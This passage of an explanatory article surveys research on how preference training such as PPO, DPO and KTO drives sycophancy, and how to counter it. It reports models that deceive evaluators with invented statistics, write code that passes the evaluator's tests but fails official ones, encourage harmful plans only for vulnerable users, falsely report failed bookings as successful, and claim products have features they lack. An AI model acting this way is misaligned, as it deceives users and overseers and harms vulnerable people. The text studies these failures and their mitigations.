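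After PPO, the model cited invented statistics and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the program written after PPO passed every test the evaluator wrote but 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before PPO.

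When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than PPO itself. They didn't train a DPO model on the same judgements, so the experiment can't show whether sampling new responses made the problem worse. The models are also old and small, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

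### Learning which users to flatter

User feedback adds another risk, because the conversation often reveals who will give the rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate the users. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct held new conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the model on the ratings with KTO.

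In one setting, users talked about personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but a few preferred encouragement to follow through on harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users preferred encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The result resembles a backdoor triggered by the users' descriptions, although nobody planted it. Most users would give lower ratings to a policy that encouraged everyone, but a policy that adapts to the user avoids almost all of that loss.

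In another setting, a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. When GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations before training, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of making the booking. Mixing in safety data didn't reliably help either, even when it made up 75% of the training examples.

The trained models often scored about as well as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not reduce the harm in the conversations about personal problems.

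The study's weakness is that it involved no real people. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded, and they concede that one of the four was unrealistic. The results show that a model can learn to single out a small group of users, but not how often it would learn to do so from real ratings. KTO is usually an offline loss, but this study used new responses in each round, as iterative DPO does.

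### Do fixed pairs protect a model?

Training on fixed pairs can still overoptimize a policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how gold reward changes as optimization against a learned reward model continues, using reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. So did IPO and SLiC, another offline loss, in the same tests on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. These losses can move probability to responses that the dataset doesn't cover.

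DPO also learns to write long answers, a problem that *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses. This is partly because raters prefer longer answers, but *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the loss also contributes. If training raises the log ratio of every token by 0.01, the implicit reward rises by 5 for a 500-token response but only 0.5 for a 50-token one. A version of DPO that is less sensitive to length shortened responses by 10 to 40% and performed better.

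Fixed preference pairs can pass on a bias that no single pair shows. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model with public training data. The researchers objected to the model's correct answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

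In half of the DPO data, the response from a large Qwen3 model was always labelled as better than the one from a tiny Qwen3 model. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. A model trained on this half alone gave in 35% of the time. Training with every label reversed lowered that rate to 0.6%.

Yet the pairs do not appear to reward sycophancy. Only 11 of about 260,000 involve a user correcting a fact, and none of those shows the model wrongly backing down. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response won only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce the sycophancy, and six other contrastive losses produced at least as much of it as DPO did. The flattery example therefore understated the risk from fixed data. Training on pairs can instill a bias even when no pair visibly shows it, if the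 winning responses come from a model with that bias.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used the same kind of flawed feedback with both PPO and DPO. In their simulated shop, a chatbot described products to an AI model playing the customer, which rated the conversation before learning whether the purchase met its needs. During PPO, the ratings rose while the customers' actual benefit fell below zero, the value of buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

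DPO led to the same failure with real people. Two hundred participants used a chatbot trained with DPO, either on these immediate ratings or on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Right after the conversation, satisfaction was almost equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once participants learned what they had bought, satisfaction was 2.65 for the first chatbot and 3.71 for the second. Of the buyers who used the first chatbot, 64% regretted their purchase, compared with 23% for the second. The PPO figures come from a different base model, so they don't show which method was affected more.

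*CroCo* (2026) compares offline and online DPO using the same reward model. On Danish tasks, offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model's average score by about 0.6 and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting score. The paper attributes the difference to online training amplifying the reward model's biases. That may be right, but the comparison covers only one model and one language, and it doesn't isolate any bias or rule out poor tuning of the online run.

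### How much sycophancy comes from preference training?

Preference labels may contribute less to sycophancy than is often assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. On three benchmarks, the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

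On the most similar benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised OLMo 3's rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%, which seems to contradict the jump from 12% to 32%. Their test was harsher, because the user's objections escalated to detailed arguments and citations. The model already gave in to these about 60% of the time before DPO, but DPO may still have made it more willing to give in to a brief complaint. In both papers, the original DPO stage of Tülu 3, another open model, slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy.

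Yang and colleagues also found that winning responses scored as more sycophantic than losing ones in all three models' preference data, by a measure based on the models' internal activations. The earlier training data, which was at least seven times larger, also leaned towards sycophancy. However, other AI models wrote much of that data after their own preference training, so biased preferences may have entered earlier than the stage-by-stage scores suggest. OLMo 3's largest late increase, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came from reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which used no preference labels.

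### Removing the bonus

If a developer can detect flattery, the most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from its reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

$$\lambda = \beta\,\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

or zero if that is negative. In the flattery example the penalty is 0.5, which keeps flattery at 5%. But the raters' bonus was a full point, so this correction stops the amplification without removing the bias. Subtracting the whole point at β = 0.1 would reduce flattery to about 0.04%.

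The same idea works in DPO. Let $A$ be 1 for a flattering response and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be the raters' bonus for flattery. If we add $b(A_w - A_l)$ to the implicit reward gap in the loss, this term accounts for the bonus, so the policy doesn't have to fit it. With $b = 1$, the gap in the example returns to the correct half point against flattery.

Finding $b$ is difficult. If raters choose flattering responses more often, a developer can't tell from their labels alone whether the raters are biased or those responses are better. The developer also needs some comparisons with trusted answers, or pairs that differ only in flattery. The detector can fail too, because subtle agreement is hard to recognize and the policy may learn forms of flattery that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty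 reduced sycophancy in best-of-$n$ sampling.

Han and colleagues had some success with a simpler check, making sure that the heart reward barely depended on response length. Response length changed by only 2%. The check didn't prevent the goodbyes, which they hadn't anticipated. They suggest counting the heart reward only when a response also scores high on helpfulness, which would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

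With better feedback, developers don't need to name each bias in advance. Ratings collected after the outcome helped with both PPO and DPO in the shop experiments, even though the outcomes were simulated. Such ratings work best when someone can check the result of the advice, such as whether a product has the promised feature. They are harder to use for emotional support, where the consequences may take months to appear. For DPO data, Blank and colleagues suggest taking winning and losing responses from models that are about equally sycophantic.

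In response to the GPT-4o case, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and allowed concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when user trials look good. Such tests could catch a model that flatters everyone, but they would have to include conversations with vulnerable users to catch one that flatters only a few of them.
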